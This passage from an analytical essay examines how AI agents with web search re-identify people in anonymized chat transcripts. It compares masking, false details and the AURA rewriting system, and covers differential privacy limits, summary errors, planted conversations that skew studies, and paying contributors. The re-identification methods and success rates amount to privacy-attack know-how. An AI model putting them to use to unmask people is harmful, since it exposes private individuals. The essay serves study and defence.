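The risk for ordinary users is lower than 47% to 48%. Wen and Li chose people who had publicly identified themselves and wrote the interviews from those people's own web pages, so the details in each interview were likely to appear online next to the person's name. The group included 128 journalists, 121 filmmakers and 101 founders or chief executives. A school secretary could describe her job just as fully, but a search might not identify her because nobody has written about her online.

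The public record made a large difference even within this group. On average, the systems confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. Wen and Li suggest this is because a professor's university, subject and publications point to one person, while an actor shares each film credit with a large cast.

Wen and Li also tried to identify the people in all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews. They counted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four attempts, at least twice with high confidence. This left 43 matches, or 3.4%, with a higher rate among scientists than in the other two groups. Some of the 43 may be wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake, and nobody outside Anthropic can check the names. The true number of identifiable people could be higher, because the rule was strict and most attempts used GPT-5.4-mini, a small model.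 Even so, 3.4% is a better guide than 47% to the risk for people who have not sought publicity.

The most relevant test on ordinary chats is very small. Ko and colleagues took 30 ChatGPT conversations that contained private matters, masked the names, email addresses and file paths, and gave all 30 to an agent with web search. The agent identified one person by combining a workplace, a rough location, a research topic and the timing of career events. The chats came from at most 12 people, so the agent identified at least one in 12 of them. Their publications and career histories were online, which made them easier to find than most people.

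None of these experiments measures what a colleague or relative could recognise without searching at all.

### Masking, false details and rewriting

Wen and Li tried several defences on 143 of the invented interviews. The starting figure in the table, which gives averages for 12 systems, is high because at least one system had already identified each of these interviews.

| Defence | Interviews still identified |
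|---|---|
| None beyond the original removal of names | 75.1% |
| Masking names, places and similar items | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| Deleting passages that a trained model marks as risky | 35.1% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34.2% |
| Telling the attacker's AI to protect privacy | 21.6% |

Wen and Li masked the text with Presidio, the Microsoft tool also used for WildChat, ShareChat and SWE-chat. It changed only 0.4% of the text, and at least one system could still identify 85% of the people, often from ordinary phrases about a job, a project and a period of years.

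False details worked better on average, but at least one system still identified 99 of the 143 people. Some systems noticed the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. False details also make a transcript less useful, since a reader who tries the wrong version of Corvane won't fix her build. They could also lead an attacker to the wrong person.

The privacy instruction had the largest effect, but a publisher cannot use it, because attackers write their own instructions. An AI company could build such an instruction into its products, but two of the five best systems used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without it. Some models also did not follow the instruction, and GPT-5 Mini on its lowest reasoning setting still identified 58% of the people. In 37% of the cases where systems withheld a name, they had already found the right one in their search results.

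Rewriting a transcript with AI can protect people much better than masking, if the AI looks for the details that identify the particular speaker. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) introduces a system called AURA that does this. A model with web search first lists the kinds of detail that might identify the speaker. Another model then tries to infer those details from the text and rewrites the text to prevent this, repeating both steps until it can no longer infer them or reaches a limit.

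AURA then compares the result with the original to find the passages that changed. It writes several possible replacements for those passages and leaves the rest of the text as it was. For example, "a twelve-person firm that makes software for vets" might become "a small software company". Other models score each version on how much private detail remains and how much useful content is lost. AURA then chooses between the versions, giving priority to privacy.

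The researchers tested AURA on 53 of Anthropic's real interviews that they had linked to a person or small group. Three AI agents with web search tried to identify the speakers from the rewritten text. To measure what information survived, an AI judge checked how many of 4,758 pairs it could still recover, where each pair combined a fact about the speaker with a point from the interview.

| Method | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
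|---|---|---|
| Masking with Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One AI rewrite, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| One AI rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| Earlier method of repeated rewriting | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with details chosen for each speaker | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, ε = 10 per word | 0 | 0.0% |

The detailed instructions covered what to preserve as well as what to change, and the model's rewrite kept more information but protected fewer people. Random word replacement hid everyone, but only by destroying the text. Its differential privacy guarantee is also weak because ε = 10 applies to each word, so by composition the total ε for a 1,000-word transcript is 10,000.

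AURA offers the best compromise of these methods, and the test was demanding because all 53 interviews had already been traced to someone. But it has no formal guarantee, and the results apply only to the three models used to attack it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such protection is "difficult to make future-proof". Rewriting may also do little to protect someone who publishes many conversations. When Pham and colleagues tested simpler rewriting tools against their attack, the tools barely reduced the share of users it recognised, because the attacker needed to recognise only one conversation from each person.

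### Why the risk grows after release

A published transcript can become easier to identify over time, as attackers get more material to compare it with. In the seventh of the interviews that Li's agent rated most highly, the scientist was probably describing a paper still under review. The agent found earlier work by a largely overlapping team, and the match may become certain once that paper is published. The programmer at Pell could become easy to identify if she gives a talk next year about the fault she fixed.

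Better models increase the risk. In Wen and Li's sample of 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 42% of the people, while GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95% on its highest reasoning setting. The comparison exaggerates the effect of time, because GPT-4.1 Mini was a small model even when it was new. But a publisher who had tested a dataset only against GPT-4.1 Mini would have badly underestimated what attackers could do 15 months later.

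Some people in AOL's published search logs could still be identified about 20 years after the logs were released. Ko and colleagues chose 40 search histories rich in places, jobs and unusual interests, and left out people who had searched for their own names. An agent identified ten people whom the researchers could confirm from public sources. Because the researchers selected promising cases, this is weak evidence about AOL users in general. But those ten people's names could now be attached to old searches about illness, debt or a family crisis.

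Anthropic advised participants to leave out identifying information, but nobody can reliably judge what will identify them. A scientist can leave out her name, but she cannot know which technical detail will match a paper she hasn't written yet. A more honest consent form would warn participants that someone may identify them later, even if the publisher removes their names.

Li and colleagues also recommend testing transcripts against several AI attackers before release. A publisher could then withhold or rewrite the ones that fail, but couldn't recall the published ones when better attackers arrive. Wen and Li avoided this problem by not releasing even their invented interviews. They are designing a service that will let researchers run tests on the interviews under controlled access. A publisher that did the same with real conversations could still remove one when a new attack succeeded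 against it.

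## How much useful knowledge survives the protections

The best rewriting system tested on Anthropic's interviews hid most speakers' identities but lost about a quarter of the information. Aggregate methods lose much more, mostly rare findings such as the programmer's fix.

### The odds of publishing a rare fix

Suppose a company tries to publish reusable findings with differential privacy. An AI model writes each working fix in a standard form, and the company counts how many people found each one. Each person can add to only one count. With ε = 1, the company adds Laplace noise of scale 1 to every count and publishes a fix if its noisy count is above a threshold T.

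The company also wants at most a one-in-a-million chance (δ) of publishing a fix that only one person found. Such a fix passes if the noise is greater than T − 1, which has a probability of ½ × e^(−(T − 1)). Setting this equal to δ gives:

T = 1 + ln(1 / (2δ)) ≈ 14.1

If n people found the fix, it appears with probability ½ × e^(−(T − n)) when n is below the threshold T, and 1 − ½ × e^(−(n − T)) when n is above it. The last column of the table gives the results when each person can add to five counts, which requires five times as much noise and a threshold of about 75.

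| People who found the fix | Chance of publication, one count each | Chance of publication, five counts each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.00002% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 0.0001% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 0.0009% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 0.4% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99.7% |

If only the programmer at Pell found her fix, a better algorithm can't make it more likely to be published. Without her conversation, the probability of publishing the fix is zero, unless an AI model could have thought of it anyway. If it is zero, differential privacy limits the probability with her conversation to e^ε × 0 + δ, which is one in a million. Applying the same rule ten times gives a limit of about 1.3% for a fix that ten people found, so the simple method's 0.8% is close to the best possible.

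The threshold is a number of people, so a company with more users can publish findings that are rarer in percentage terms. Twenty people are one in 50,000 of a million users, but one in five million of 100 million users. The company still can't share a solution until twenty people have found it, and in the first days after an update, fewer than twenty may have done so.

### Why practice is harsher

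People describe the same fix in different ways. Suppose twenty people found it, but the model recorded it in three different wordings, with counts of 10, 6 and 4. The chance of publishing the fix in any wording falls from 99.9% to less than 1%. The model could merge similar wordings, but if it merges too freely, it may drop the version number that determines whether the fix works.

The privacy budget also has to cover everything the company publishes. If ε = 1 had to cover a person's contributions to twelve monthly reports, with one count in each, the threshold would be about 188.

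Sampling further increases the number of people who must find the fix before it meets the threshold. In a study of one conversation in 400, about 8,000 people would have to find it for twenty of them to be in the sample. Sampling itself provides some privacy, so the company could use a lower threshold, but even a threshold of two would require about 800 people.

Systems that publish keywords have a further problem because a list of words doesn't explain a method. If "Corvane", "build", "cache" and "disable" all passed the threshold, a reader couldn't tell whether disabling the cache fixes the build or breaks it, and a model writing a description from those words could get it wrong.

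### What survived in Urania

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and compared its summaries with those of their simplified copy of Clio. In one test, they treated the copy's topics as the correct answer and measured what share of them Urania also found:

| Setting | Total ε | Topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | no guarantee | 90.7% |
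| "Very low privacy" | 17 | 72.3% |
| "Low privacy" | 14 | 46.1% |
| "Medium privacy" | 8 | 27.1% |
| "High privacy" | 5 | 7.8% |

Even the weak privacy guarantee of ε = 5 removed more than 90% of the topics. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the private clustering step, which produces fewer usable cluster centres as the noise increases and places some far from any conversation. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Between the first two private settings, Urania lost only 11% of its summaries but 36% of its topic coverage, so the noise may eliminate whole kinds of conversation, though the researchers couldn't tell which.

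The choice of keywords also mattered. At the "low privacy" setting, Urania found 58.9% of the topics using keywords that an AI model suggested from the private conversations, 51.4% using a list from public data, and 46.1% using keywords chosen by word statistics. The public list uses none of the privacy budget.

Urania looks much better on other measures. An AI judge preferred its summaries to the copy's in 62% to 70% of comparisons. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between a Urania summary and the closest one from the copy stayed near 0.75 at every setting. But this score covers only the summaries Urania published, so it would stay high even if Urania published one good summary and missed every other topic. When the judge scored each system separately on how well it summarised the original conversations, both averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

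In one conversation, a user asked how to use Bash, a command-line language, to convert the last character of a file to hexadecimal. The copy of Clio put this under "Scripting and Command-Line Task Automation Requests", and Urania put it under "Software Development, Version Control, and Educational Resources". Urania's label is vaguer, but someone with the same question would learn nothing from either. Much of the loss of reusable findings comes from summarising conversations by topic, before any noise is added.

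These results come from one public dataset, and a company with more conversations could get better results at the same ε. The Gemini image study had far more conversations and a much smaller ε, but it had no noise-free version to compare its clusters with, so nobody knows how many topics it missed.

### What survived in DP-SPIN

DP-SPIN, which measures a fixed list of concepts, keeps more of what it sets out to measure. Razeghi compared the ten concepts with the highest noisy totals to the true top ten. In the user-level tests on Amazon and Yelp reviews, the noisy top ten kept nearly all of the true top ten's combined weight at every ε tested. Noise can easily swap concepts near tenth place when their totals are similar, but the reader loses little.

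Razeghi also tested whether a rare theme would survive by adding an invented concept to the list and inserting artificial records about it. The concept seldom appeared in the published plan when few records supported it, but appeared more often as the number of records grew. Noise is only part of the reason, because a top-ten list would leave out a small theme even if every total were exact.

An AI judge then scored the summaries from 1 to 5. The table shows average scores across complaints to the US consumer finance regulator, Amazon reviews and Yelp reviews, all at ε = 1. The two simpler methods add noise to counts of fixed keywords or categories. The last row is Razeghi's own version of Urania with a public keyword list.

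| Method | Coverage | Insight | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SPIN | 4.8 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| Noisy keyword counts | 5.0 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Noisy category counts | 5.0 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Urania-style keywords | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

These scores are a weak measure of how much knowledge survived, because the judge compared each summary only with the data its writer had received. On Yelp, the category method published three counts, and its summary reported that high ratings were the most common, followed by low and then medium ones. It scored 5 for coverage and 3.3 for insight, the same insight score as DP-SPIN's list of ten restaurant themes. Each method also had only three summaries per dataset, so a one-point change in one summary's score would move the method's average for that dataset by a third of a point.

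A better test would have people answer practical questions using each summary. From DP-SPIN's summary of the finance complaints, they could learn that wrong information on credit reports was a leading problem, but not how anyone got a report corrected.

### Facts that no single user knew

Private data can also contain facts that none of the people in it know. In *Web-scale Pharmacovigilance* (2013), White, Tatonetti and colleagues studied a year of web searches from 2010, made by about six million people who had agreed to share them. The researchers looked at searches for paroxetine, an antidepressant, and pravastatin, which lowers cholesterol. Taking both drugs can raise blood sugar, but researchers first reported this in 2011.

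About 10% of the people who searched for both drugs also searched for terms related to high blood sugar, compared with 4% to 5% of those who searched for only one. The researchers already knew which interaction to look for, so they showed that search logs could contain such a signal but did not discover a new one. A follow-up by White, Harpaz and colleagues, *Toward Enhanced Pharmacovigilance Using Patient-Generated Data on the Internet*, tested searches from 80 million consenting users against a standard set of known drug reactions. Search logs detected the reactions about as well as the US drug regulator's reporting system, and the two sources complemented each other.

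Differential privacy would preserve a finding such as a link between a pair of drugs and high blood sugar. Suppose 1,000 people asked about both drugs and 100 of them also asked about high blood sugar, when 40 or 50 would be normal. At ε = 1, the noise on each count would usually be 3 or less, too small to hide the difference. No individual's story has to appear, because the finding comes from comparing groups.

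Finding an unknown interaction this way would be harder. There are almost 500,000 possible pairs of 1,000 drugs, and testing them all at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 25,000 false alarms. The pairs would also have to share the privacy budget. A signal would therefore justify a medical study, but not a change in prescription on its own.

The method also requires linking one person's questions over months. Clio assigns each conversation to a cluster separately, so it would miss the connection if someone asked about the drugs in March and about constant thirst in May. Anthropic says it would reconsider its privacy threat model if it ever supported research that follows people over time. Such a study would need user-level privacy because it would draw on a person's whole history.

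AI conversations could contain better evidence than searches, because people may mention doses and dates. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Nour, Spielman and colleagues analysed over 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's assistant from January 2026. They used AI to sort the conversations into 12 main kinds of intent and checked its labels against those of human experts. They also examined whom the questions were about and how use varied by device and time of day. As *Chatbot health use reveals personal and practical needs* points out, the data covers what people asked but not what they did afterwards, so these usage patterns can't show whether the advice helped.

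### Errors in AI-written summaries

The size of privacy noise is known in advance, but errors by the models that analyze the conversations can be much larger and harder to detect. Suppose 1% of 250,000 conversations contain a certain fault, and a model flags all 2,500 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will report 7,450 cases, about two-thirds of them false. That overcount of 4,950 is far larger than an error of 3 from privacy noise.

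Some mistakes in Anthropic's 2026 pilot came from the wording of questions. Anthropic's own staff revise their questions many times over several weeks, but outside partners couldn't, because every new set of results needed a privacy review. Anthropic found that some questions that worked well in the partners' trials on WildChat produced misleading categories with Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

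A question can also make the model report something that isn't in the conversation. In an invented example from Anthropic's guidance, the question is about the user's attitude to running, but the user only asked for book recommendations. The model concludes that the user dislikes running and prefers sitting still. Similarly, if researchers ask what Claude did wrong in each conversation, they will get a fault for every one. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable", or first using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations.

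Clio's descriptions also tend to exaggerate harm. Clio prompts Claude to slightly prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which helps staff notice real problems but also produces false alarms. It can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer given without hedging "overconfidence". A cluster's name may describe its worst conversations better than its typical ones. Anthropic therefore warns researchers not to use these clusters to measure how common a harm is.

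The size of a cluster is uncertain too, because Clio's clusters, like Urania's, change from run to run and can split one topic among several clusters. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic, but each conversation goes into only one cluster. If the programmer spent half an hour on a report before asking about her build, her conversation might not be counted among those about software faults.

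### Planted conversations that change the results

An attacker can also plant conversations to distort a study without learning anything about its users. A company might do this to make its product look popular, and marketers have already considered scripting public Grok chats for a similar purpose. Anthropic treats this as a threat to the research rather than to privacy, and considers it impractical for the same reasons as an attack on a single user.

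Random sampling protects less against an advertiser who plants conversations to inflate a topic than against someone looking for one man's illness, because any planted conversation that reaches the sample helps the advertiser. The advertiser could also keep planting conversations for months, without needing to know when a study would take place.

Surprising findings about small topics are the easiest to fake, because the number of conversations someone would have to plant depends on the topic's size. If a study samples 250,000 conversations from 100 million, raising a topic's share by one percentage point would take about a million planted conversations. But a topic with a 0.01% share, such as requests for voting advice before the US midterms, would have only 25 conversations in that sample, and planting about 10,000 among the 100 million would double its share.

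Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because it protects fake users as well as real ones. A user-level limit does help, because the attacker would then need many accounts, which companies can try to detect. Clio's minimum number of accounts helps less, because a heavy user can still enlarge a cluster that already meets it.

### Findings that were wrong from the start

A finding can pass through every step unchanged and still be false. In an Oxford University experiment with 1,300 participants, people who used chatbots to research invented medical situations made no better decisions than people who used web searches or their own judgement, according to ScienceAlert. The chatbots identified the condition 95% of the time when given a complete written description. Sentinel Colorado reports that participants often left out necessary information and had trouble telling the good parts of the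 replies from the bad.

The researchers ran the experiment in 2024, so its results don't show how well current models perform. But the problem they found still matters, because a user can finish a conversation confident in a wrong answer, and an AI model that summarises the conversation may record that answer as a solution.

A release threshold counts how many people share a finding, not whether the finding is true. If twenty people independently repaired their builds with the same setting, their agreement would be good evidence that the setting works. But if an assistant gave twenty people the same bad advice and none of them reported back, the count would also be twenty. A common error can therefore easily pass the threshold, and a correct fix that only one person found almost never will.

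Researchers could reduce this problem by counting only conversations in which the user reported a result. This works fairly well for software, where the user can paste in the output of a successful build. It works much less well for tax or medicine, where the outcome may come months later and the user may never report it.

### Which method suits which knowledge

For known subjects, the best choice is a fixed list with noisy counts and a user-level limit. The results can be compared from month to month, and the noise hardly affects counts that include thousands of people. Researchers should first check the AI's labels on conversations they are allowed to read, preferably ones that resemble the private data.

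Open-ended clusters are better for finding subjects that nobody put on the list. Researchers can then add those subjects and measure them. To answer a question like the one about the two drugs, researchers need to plan the comparison in advance, link each person's history, and protect that history as a whole.

A programmer who finds a rare fix has to publish a write-up, because privacy methods that hide one person's contribution will also hide a finding that only she made. Once the fix is public, other people's private conversations could help check it. A company can count how many users tried it and said that it worked or failed, then add noise to both counts. It needs no release threshold, because the fix is no longer secret. With 52 successes and 8 failures, noise of about 3 would still leave a clear result. The counts would probably understate how well the fix works, since people whose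 builds succeed often leave without telling the assistant.

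## Credit, payment and the willingness to contribute

The programmer at Pell has little to gain from writing up her fix, because her own build already works. Writing it up and checking it for her employer's secrets might take fifteen minutes, and missing one could get her into trouble at work.

Suppose ten programmers each find one fix. Publishing a fix takes time and risk worth $20 to its finder, and saves each of the other nine $5. If all ten publish, each gets $45 of help and ends up $25 better off. But any one of them could keep her fix private and still get the $45 of help without giving up the $20. If all ten do this, nobody gains. Economists call this a public-good problem, and they call someone who takes the help without contributing a free rider.

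An assistant that drafts the write-up makes the problem smaller. If publishing cost the programmer only $3, she would still be $3 better off not publishing, but a little recognition might change her mind.

### Why people answered strangers' questions

Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026) say in *From Competition to Collaboration* that forum users contribute for reputation, reciprocity and a sense of belonging. On Stack Overflow, a contributor earns reputation points when other users vote for her answers, and anyone can see her total.

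AI could weaken this reward by making everybody's answers look expert. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland calls this "signal compression" in a working paper, *When Effort Stops Signalling*. He followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months, according to *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* in Infrastructure News. Less established users had always tended to leave sooner, but after generative AI became widely available in 2022, high-reputation users left at an increasing rate and steadily closed the gap.

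Ching concludes that experts leave because their knowledge no longer stands out from a chatbot's, but records of who stopped posting can't establish that motive. Experts may have left because there were fewer questions, or because the remaining ones took more work. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to rate the difficulty of Python questions on Stack Overflow. In the three years after ChatGPT's release, the share rated advanced rose from 15% to 53.8%, while the share rated basic fell to about 6.7%. Volunteers with only ten minutes to spare now have much less to choose from, and newcomers have fewer easy questions on which to build a reputation.

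Evidence also suggests that questioners could still recognise good answers. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) compared Stack Overflow users who had mostly answered questions before ChatGPT with users who had mostly asked them. After the release, the habitual answerers posted fewer answers, but the share that questioners accepted immediately rose by about 2.3 percentage points. For the habitual askers, that share fell by 2 points, and their answers came to resemble ChatGPT's more closely. If AI had made expert and amateur answers indistinguishable, the gap in acceptance between the two groups should have narrowed. Questioners may just have trusted familiar names more, but that would also mean that reputation still counted. However, the data end in November 2023, and later models write much better answers.

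Kim and colleagues also found that the habitual askers posted more answers per person after ChatGPT's release. The average rose largely because people who answered only occasionally had stopped. About 7,300 habitual askers answered at least one question in the year before ChatGPT, and about 3,400 did in the year after. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI let people contribute who had been willing but lacked the knowledge or confidence, but their breakdown gives this little support.

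Signal compression does seem to occur elsewhere. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found that applicants on a job platform who put in more effort used to send employers stronger signals, but among applications written with the platform's AI tool, more effort went with weaker signals. People can respond without withdrawing, though. *When Generative AI Devalues Quantity Signals* (2026) found that users of HackerRank, a site where programmers solve coding problems partly to impress employers, shifted from submitting many solutions to attempting harder problems.

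A forum could encourage the same shift by rewarding contributions that are hard to fake. Kim and colleagues propose giving credit for first-hand experience, corrections, counterexamples and newly discovered problems. The programmer can offer a setting she has tested on a real build, which is more than a model's fluent prose offers.

### Why credit conflicts with privacy

Crediting someone means showing that a published result depended on them, which conflicts with differential privacy's requirement that the result barely depend on any one person. A page that says "this fix came from the programmer at Pell" would not exist without her, so it cannot satisfy differential privacy with an ε small enough to protect her.

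Livni, Moran and colleagues (2024), in *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression*, looked for a definition that allows some of each. In their version, a procedure M takes a dataset D and produces a result along with a list of the people it credits. For each person i, either M always credits her, or this must hold for every set S of possible outputs:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S, given that i is not credited] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D without i) ∈ S] + δ

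The same limit must hold with the two probabilities swapped. So if the procedure doesn't credit someone, the output should be about as likely as if the procedure had never seen her data. If it never credits anyone, the definition becomes ordinary differential privacy.

This fits a page that combines the programmer's signed write-up with noisy counts of how many other people tried her fix. She has given permission and gets the credit. Removing any one of the others from the data would barely change the page.

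If two users publish identical fixes, removing either one alone would not change the answer, so under this definition the procedure need not credit either. Removing both, however, would lose the fix. An AI company that credited only sources whose removal would change an answer could therefore leave out the people who independently confirmed a fix.

Choosing whom to credit can also reveal private information, because the choice depends on what people wrote. Livni and colleagues consider a stricter system in which the choice itself must be differentially private. If a fraction p of n conversations is useful, they prove that the expected share of useful ones among those chosen can be at most:

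p × e^ε + δ × n

The share of conversations that contain a reusable finding is normally tiny. If it is one in ten, differentially private selection at ε = 1 can raise it to at most 27% among the selected conversations. If it is one in 10,000, the limit is about one in 3,700, so a company would have to select about 3,700 conversations to expect one worth writing up.

Private selection therefore can't do much to find rare fixes. The assistant could instead notice a likely finding during the programmer's session and ask whether she wants to publish it. If she declines, nothing about the conversation has to leave the session, and other people learn nothing from the fact that the assistant asked.

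### Credit without a public name

A contributor can get some credit without giving her real name. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that records contributions to AI systems and the credits they earn. For instance, someone who writes a test for an AI model might earn credit when the test catches a fault in a later version. The ledger can assign credits to a pseudonym, to an organisation acting for the contributors, or to a whole group.

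A pseudonym lets the programmer build a reputation only if readers can connect her posts, but connected posts also make her easier to identify, as the tests on Reddit users showed. She could use one pseudonym for Corvane and another for tax questions. An attacker would then learn less from either one, but her good record on Corvane wouldn't help readers trust her posts about tax.

Group credit hides a contributor better when the group is large. "Contributed by Pell's engineers" does little to hide an engineer at a twelve-person firm, but "contributed by the Corvane users' group" could hide her among hundreds of people. However, her share of the credit shrinks as the group grows, and she can't easily mention it in a job application.

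She could also keep a private receipt. Before publishing anonymously, she would compute a digest of the write-up combined with her name and a long random number. She would publish the digest beside the write-up, and it would reveal nothing about her. Years later, she could give an employer her name and the random number, and he could recompute the digest to check that it matches. This would prove that she was involved in publishing the text, but not that she discovered the fix. She would gain no public reputation in the meantime, and the employer could tell other people what she had shown him.

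Publishing under her own name gives her the most credit and lets readers ask her questions. The risk may be small for a build setting, once she has removed the server name and Pell has agreed, but it could be serious for a finding about her own illness. She should therefore be able to choose separately for each finding, rather than through a single account-wide setting.

### An exchange between AI companies and forums

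Fono and colleagues propose that an AI company send questions its model can't answer to a public forum, where experts might answer them. The forum would get interesting questions, and the company could train on the answers. Neither would pay the other. Fono and colleagues argue that volunteers might lose trust if their forum sold their unpaid work, and that a forum dependent on an AI company's money might gradually adopt the company's priorities.

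In each round of their model, the company starts with a pool of questions, perhaps from conversations where users seemed dissatisfied, and sends the forum up to 100. It keeps the rest secret because they could expose weaknesses in its AI. The forum then publishes up to 50 of these 100, using selection rules it doesn't disclose.

To test this, Fono and colleagues simulated a year of weekly rounds with about 396,000 real questions from five Stack Exchange sites. Three small open models stood in for the company's AI. They measured the company's benefit from a question by its perplexity, which is how poorly the model predicted its wording. They measured the forum's benefit by the question's number of views, adjusted to make weeks and sites comparable.

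The two sides wanted different questions. The average correlation between perplexity and views was −0.064, so a question that puzzled the model was no more likely to interest the public. The company did best when it also learned what the forum tended to accept, and ranked questions by:

perplexity × estimated chance of acceptance

Suppose one question has a perplexity of 60 and a 10% chance of acceptance, and another has a perplexity of 20 and a 60% chance. Multiplying perplexity by the chance of acceptance gives scores of 6 and 12, so the company should send the second, easier question.

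The table compares three strategies with an ideal arrangement in which both sides share everything they know. The ranges cover the three models.

| How the company picks questions | Share of ideal benefit to the company | Share of ideal benefit to the forum |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 14–16% | 37% |
| Highest perplexity | 38–50% | 25–31% |
| Perplexity × chance of acceptance | 51–63% | 59–70% |

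A company that considered only its own needs would leave the forum worse off than if it selected at random. Taking the forum's preferences into account helped both. These shares are probably slight underestimates, because Fono and colleagues compared each side with the best result it got under any of several cooperative methods.

The experiment shows that two secretive organisations could agree on which questions to publish, but not that anyone would answer them. All the questions came from people who had already chosen to post in public, and the simulation counted views instead of new answers. Perplexity is also a doubtful measure of what a model needs to learn. One of the highest-scoring questions was titled "Elasticsearch Match Specified", which is hard to predict mainly because it makes little sense.

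The model also leaves out the user whose question the company sends. It protects the secrets of the company and the forum, but a question drawn from the programmer's conversation could contain Pell's secrets. A real exchange would need her consent and a rewritten question. Telling her when an answer arrived would also help, since she could then test it and report back.

### What it would cost to pay people

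Companies already offer free services in return for data. Ghosh and Roth (2010) asked in *Selling Privacy at Auction* what a fair price in money would be. In their model, an analyst wants to know how many of n people have, say, an embarrassing illness. Each person names a price for her loss of privacy, in the simplest case a fixed amount per unit of ε.

One of their auctions, FairQuery, starts with a budget B and sorts people from cheapest to most expensive. It buys from the first k people, where k is the largest number that satisfies:

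(price of person k) / (n − k) ≤ B / k

Each seller gets a privacy guarantee of ε = 1/(n − k). The auction counts the sellers who have the illness, assumes that half of the non-sellers have it too, and adds Laplace noise of scale n − k. A seller's payment doesn't depend on the price she named, so she can't gain by exaggerating it.

Suppose 1,000 people have prices of $1, $2 and so on up to $1,000 per unit of ε. These are the results for two budgets:

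| Budget | People who sell | Payment to each | ε | Scale of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,200 | 800 | $4 | 0.005 | 200 |
| $18,050 | 950 | $19 | 0.02 | 50 |

The larger budget cuts the noise to a quarter but costs more than five times as much, because the analyst has to recruit people who care more about privacy and also pay everyone else for giving up more of theirs.

Those people may differ from the rest in the trait the analyst wants to measure. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 have the illness, and those 200 ask the highest prices. With the smaller budget, the auction counts no cases among the 800 sellers and adds 100 for the other 200, so its estimate before noise is half the true number. Studies that offer everyone the same small reward also have this problem, but in those studies nobody can see who stayed away.

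The price a person asks for their data can itself reveal private information. If Alice asks for much more money after visiting a cancer specialist, others could infer something about her health from her price. Ghosh and Roth prove that when prices can be related to the data in unknown ways, no auction of the usual kind can compensate everyone for this extra loss of privacy and still produce a usefully accurate result. They show that some protection is possible if everyone's price lies within a known range.

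Payments for usage patterns could be tiny. In a study of a million people that could do without 10,000 of them, ε would be 0.0001, and someone who wanted $1,000 per unit of ε would accept ten cents. Paying for the programmer's fix is different because publishing it reveals the whole finding, so the price has to cover her time and whatever risk remains after she edits it.

*Dealer* (2020) describes a marketplace that pays people according to how much their data improves a model, with extra for those who accept a larger ε. It uses the Shapley value, which is the average amount a person adds across all the orders in which people could join. If two users each supply the same fix, worth $10, whoever joins first adds $10 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half the orders, so each gets $5. This is fairer than a rule that pays neither user because the other's copy would suffice.

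### Who responds to payment, and with what

Researchers have already compensated people for chats on a small scale. *Bowling with ChatGPT* paid them money, while WildChat gave them free chatbot access and drew little coding. Programmers whose employers already provided an assistant had little reason to use WildChat's chatbots. The offer of free access may therefore have failed to attract people with reusable findings about software, but WildChat had no comparison group to separate the effect of the offer from that of anonymity.

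A cash payment would probably appeal most to people with time to spare and little concern about privacy. Paying for each conversation would also give people a reason to produce more of them. Paying for an existing history would weaken that incentive, at least until people learn that their future chats will be worth money too.

The theory of data auctions doesn't protect against invented conversations. Ghosh and Roth assume that a hospital or a blood test can confirm each person's answer, and *Privacy Auctions for Recommender Systems* (2011) also assumes that people can't lie about their data. But people can lie to a chatbot themselves or use another chatbot to do it.

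Suppose a public pool pays $2 for each accepted fix. The programmer would spend $20 worth of time and risk to earn it, so she wouldn't contribute for the money alone. A fraudster could generate a plausible fix for two cents. Even if reviewers rejected 95% of his submissions, he would earn an average of ten cents from each. A small payment could therefore attract more fake fixes than real ones, and honest contributions would be hard to find.

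The Shapley value can make matters worse by rewarding duplicate submissions. If one of the two users with the same $10 fix submits it again from a second account, the marketplace counts three equal contributors and pays each $3.33, so the user with two accounts gets $6.67 and the honest one gets $3.33.

Unpaid reputation systems also attract fake contributions, because an account with many points can be valuable to someone looking for work or advertising a product. Stack Overflow banned AI-generated content on 5 December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release.

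Payment is safer if it depends on results. The pool could withhold payment until several established users had confirmed the fix on their own builds, or until an automatic test had reproduced both the fault and the repair. A fraudster could try to fake the confirmations, but would need accounts with good records to do so. Findings in fields other than software are harder to test, so there I would rather pay trained people to check and write up what users volunteer than pay users for their conversations.

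### Who gains from the pool

If the programmer publishes her fix, most people who benefit may never see her name. An AI company can copy her write-up and use it to answer thousands of paying customers. The customers save time and the company keeps their subscriptions, but the programmer gets no votes from them because they don't visit her page.

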